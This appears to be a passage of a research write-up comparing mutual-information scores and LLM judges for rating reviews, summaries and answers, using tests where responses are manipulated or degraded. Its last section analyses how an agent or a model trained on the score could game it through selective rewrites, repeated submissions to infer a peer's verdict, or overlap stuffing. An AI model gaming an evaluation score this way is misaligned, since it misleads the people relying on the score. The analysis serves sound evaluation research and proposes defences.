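Xu and colleagues tested that directly in August 2026 by changing one response at a time, leaving its reference alone, and checking whether the average score changed. They used seven datasets: reviews from ICLR 2026, two sets of student peer grading, two sets of summaries (SummEval and SPACE), and two sets of long answers to questions (LFQA-E and MedAESQA, which covers medical questions). Most tests involved about 200 responses.

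The experiments use six manipulations. One rephrases the responses, and another appends the same empty sentences to every response. In the other four, a language model keeps the structure and topics but rewrites the opinions to be more favourable, less favourable, hedged ("may have some merit") or extreme ("a groundbreaking contribution"). Some manipulations don't suit some datasets (a news summary, for example, has no verdict to shift), which leaves 30 combinations. A score fails if its average rises significantly after the manipulation.

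The six degradations are deleting every other sentence, having a model fill the resulting gaps, compressing the response to about a tenth of its length, reversing its verdict, replacing it with a response to another source, and writing a new response from superficial information such as an abstract. These make 37 combinations. In these tests, a score fails if its average does not drop significantly.

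Claude Haiku 4.5, the critic in the statement-level score, also served as TVD-MI's critic here, and four models took the role of judge.

| Score | Significant rises in 30 manipulation tests | Missed degradations in 37 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Statement-level score | 0 | 3 |
| TVD-MI | 0 | 15 |
| GEM | 7 | 5 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18 | 4 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 19 | 5 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 5 |
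| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 26 | 10 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rewarded 20 of the 30 manipulations as a judge and none as a critic. The model, the texts and the rewrites were the same in both roles, so the difference must come from the question and the way the program combines the answers. Robertson and Koyejo found a similar contrast with GPT-4o-mini, but of the four judges that model is the easiest to manipulate and the worst at noticing degradations, so their comparison somewhat overstated TVD-MI's advantage. The newer judges do better but are still unreliable. All four are small or mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, and a stronger judge might do better.

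The table shows zero false rises for both TVD-MI and the statement-level score, but this is stronger evidence of resistance to manipulation for the statement-level score. A score passes a manipulation test if the program finds no significant rise, so a score that hardly reacts to anything will pass nearly all of them. Random numbers would produce only one or two false rises in 30 tests, but they would also miss nearly all the degradations, so the second column helps to identify insensitive scores. TVD-MI missed 15 degradations, which suggests that its zero is partly due to insensitivity. The statement-level score missed only 3, so it can clearly react to changes in the responses, and it still showed no significant rise when they were manipulated.

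Even that score may have risen where no significant rise was found. When Xu and colleagues added filler to one set of student reviews, the statement-level score changed by +0.05 ± 0.06 standard deviations. The Sonnet judge's score changed by +0.10 ± 0.06, which counts as a failure, but the true effects could be equal.

TVD-MI did poorly here but succeeded ten times out of ten in the earlier study. Much of the difference probably comes from the number of comparisons. Robertson and Koyejo compared each response with the 29 others to the same source, whereas Xu and colleagues compared each one with one matched reference and four mismatched ones. A yes-or-no answer about one reference is a very rough measurement, and Xu and colleagues suggest repeated calls and larger pools of mismatched references to reduce the noise.

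GEM failed seven times, but the increases in its score were small. Five of the failures were on the ICLR 2026 reviews, where rephrasing raised its average score by 0.07 standard deviations, and making opinions hedged or more favourable raised it by 0.13. Rephrasing the same reviews raised the score by 0.25 with the Sonnet judge and by 0.17 with GPT-5-mini. The 2024 prompt, which produced no significant rise, mainly asked for better language, not a reorganised review.

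### What the counts leave out

A count of failures doesn't show how large the changes are, so the next table gives the average change, measured in standard deviations, for one set of student peer reviews. The first six rows are manipulations and the last three are degradations.

| Change | ROUGE-L | BLEU | BERTScore | GEM | TVD-MI | Statement-level | Judge (Sonnet 4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
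| rephrased | +0.47 | +0.68 | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
| filler added | +0.48 | +0.41 | +0.10 | +0.06 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 |
| more favourable | −0.29 | +0.19 | −0.13 | −0.41 | −0.06 | −0.14 | −0.19 |
| less favourable | −0.55 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.01 | +0.03 | −0.19 | +0.16 |
| hedged | +0.19 | +0.58 | −0.02 | −0.23 | +0.05 | −0.04 | +0.13 |
| extreme | +0.45 | +0.64 | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.13 |
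| verdict reversed | +0.28 | +0.63 | −0.06 | −0.39 | −0.21 | −0.84 | −0.99 |
| every other sentence deleted | −0.04 | −0.19 | +0.05 | −0.46 | −0.05 | −0.25 | −0.43 |
| cut to a tenth | −2.43 | −2.18 | +0.19 | −0.61 | −0.12 | −0.24 | −0.39 |

The similarity metrics do not reliably penalize manipulation. ROUGE-L rises significantly under four of the six manipulations and BLEU under five, by several times as much as the judge's score. Both also rise when the rewrite reverses the verdict. BERTScore hardly changes under any manipulation in the table, even the removal of half the sentences. On the ICLR reviews, it rose by 1.33 standard deviations when a model cut them to a tenth of their length. In *MATCHA*, Li, Etoglu and colleagues find more generally that word-overlap and embedding metrics routinely give nearly identical scores to texts that contradict each other.

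On other datasets the similarity metrics move in the opposite direction. Rephrasing lowers ROUGE-L on all six, by as much as 1.97 standard deviations on the second set of student reviews. ROUGE-L passes the rephrasing test there only because it penalises a change that was supposed to preserve the meaning. An honest reviewer who asks a language model to tidy her prose would lower her score far more than a reviewer in the first dataset who deletes half her sentences. Whether a rewrite helps or hurts probably depends on the length and style of the references, which an agent can learn from a few examples.

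Xu and colleagues treat reversing the verdict as a degradation, although reversing every verdict leaves the true mutual information unchanged. On this set of reviews, the statement-level score falls by 0.84 because its critic judges whether the candidate *supports* each claim in the reference. TVD-MI, whose critic judges only whether two responses belong together, falls by 0.21 and does not detect the reversal at all on the other two sets. The statement-level score does better on this test because it departs from mutual information, in a way most editors would welcome.

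### Responses written from superficial information

All three of the statement-level score's misses involve the same degradation, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 writes a new response after seeing only the headline and first paragraph of a news story or, in the question-answering data, only the question. The judges did worse in one sense, because they gave these responses higher scores. Sonnet's scores rose by 0.28 standard deviations on SummEval, 0.69 on LFQA-E and 1.18 on MedAESQA. Xu and colleagues count this as a failure of direction, whereas the mutual-information scores only failed to fall.

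The judges may have been right in some of these cases. In a question-answering task, the source is the question, so a model that sees the question has everything the original respondent had, plus whatever it learned in training. Its medical answer may be better than the one it replaces. News stories usually put the main facts in the first paragraph, so a summary of that paragraph is a decent summary of the story. The theorem also does not apply to these responses, because the model writes them from the source without using the original response, and so they are not post-processing.

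On the peer reviews, where an abstract does leave out most of the paper, the statement-level score detected the loss of information in both datasets that include this test. All four judges missed it on the ICLR reviews. These results support the score more strongly than the question-answering results count against it.

### Agreement with human ratings

Four of the datasets come with human ratings of each response. The table gives the rank correlation between these ratings and each score for unaltered responses.

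| Score | Student reviews, first set | Student reviews, second set | SummEval | MedAESQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Statement-level score | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | −0.13 | −0.06 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
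| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

The best judge beats the best mutual-information score on every dataset, and by more than a factor of two on SummEval. BERTScore, despite its faults under manipulation, also beats the mutual-information scores on SummEval. Their correlation of about 0.2 on summaries and medical answers is too low to rank individual responses with any confidence.

Some of the judges' higher correlation with human ratings is to be expected, because people also like clear, well-organised text, and a judge that rewards polish will agree with them when nobody is gaming the score. Rewarding polish also makes the judge easy to manipulate. How much this matters depends on whether the respondents know the scoring rule and care about the result. On this evidence, the judge is the better choice for an internal comparison of summaries that nobody has tuned to the score. When authors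 or models stand to gain from a high score, the judge's higher correlation may not carry over, because it was measured on responses that nobody had tried to manipulate.

Xu and colleagues chose the three mutual-information scores for the manipulation tests from twelve, mainly by these correlations. They did not choose them for passing the manipulation tests, so selection does not explain the zeros. The nine they did not test for manipulation include GPPM's judgment version. Some combinations had poor correlations, so deriving a score from mutual information does not guarantee that it will be any good. One statement-level variant that estimates total variation directly had a correlation of −0.396 on the second set of student reviews. The negative correlation is unsurprising because the variant's formula, as explained in the section on estimation, rewards departures from independence in either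 direction.

### Training on the score

All of the tests so far use rewrites chosen in advance. An agent that optimises its response picks its rewrite to raise the score, which exposes weaknesses that an average over fixed rewrites hides.

Suppose an agent can produce 100 rewrites with the same content, and the estimator's errors on them average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A fixed rewrite then gains nothing on average, and the score passes the test. If the errors are roughly bell-shaped, the best of the 100 rewrites gains about 0.125. An agent with a copy of the critic can find a good rewrite without seeing the reference by writing plausible references itself and keeping the rewrite that scores best against them. Because this is still post-processing, the gain under a bounded critic can never exceed the amount by which the critic underestimated the honest response, but the search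 will find any gain available within that limit.

The limit no longer holds if the scorer lets the agent try several versions against the real reference. A reviewer who can submit both "accept" and "reject" and keep the higher score will always agree with her peer. She gains as much as if she had copied his verdict, because she can infer it from the scores. A scorer can prevent this by accepting only one submission per source.

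Training a language model on the score goes further than rewriting existing responses, because the model reads the source and writes a new response each time. The inequality therefore does not limit what the model can learn to include. Training can teach it overlap stuffing, such as naming the dataset in every review. If the models that write the references are also trained on the score, all the models can converge on whatever is easiest to agree on.

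A few experiments use the score in training. Qiu and colleagues took an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier fine-tuning had made less truthful and trained it with their score as the reward. The model regained most of the lost truthfulness, even when the probabilities came from a model with only 135 million parameters and no training for the task. Such a small model could hardly have taught the larger one any facts, so the reward seems to have restored truthful behaviour that the larger model was still capable of. This result is encouraging and shows more than a fixed rewrite can. But a model with a known defect can easily improve its score by undoing the defect. The harder test is to start with a good model and continue training until honest improvement runs out, because exploiting the estimator's errors then becomes the easiest way to raise the score.

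In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also train without correct answers. Xu and colleagues cite the work as an example of using signals inspired by peer prediction to improve a model's reasoning. The score would be most useful for peer reviews, but they have no answer key. Reasoning problems are a comparatively safe place to start because researchers can withhold the answer key during training and use it afterwards to check whether accuracy rose along with the reward.

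Xu and colleagues leave adaptive tests of their scores to future work, proposing that an adversary search for changes that raise the score without adding relevant information. Such a test needs a second measure of content that the adversary cannot optimise. For example, human readers could compare a sample of the higher-scoring responses with the source. Without a second measure, the experimenter cannot tell whether a higher score reflects manipulation or a better response.
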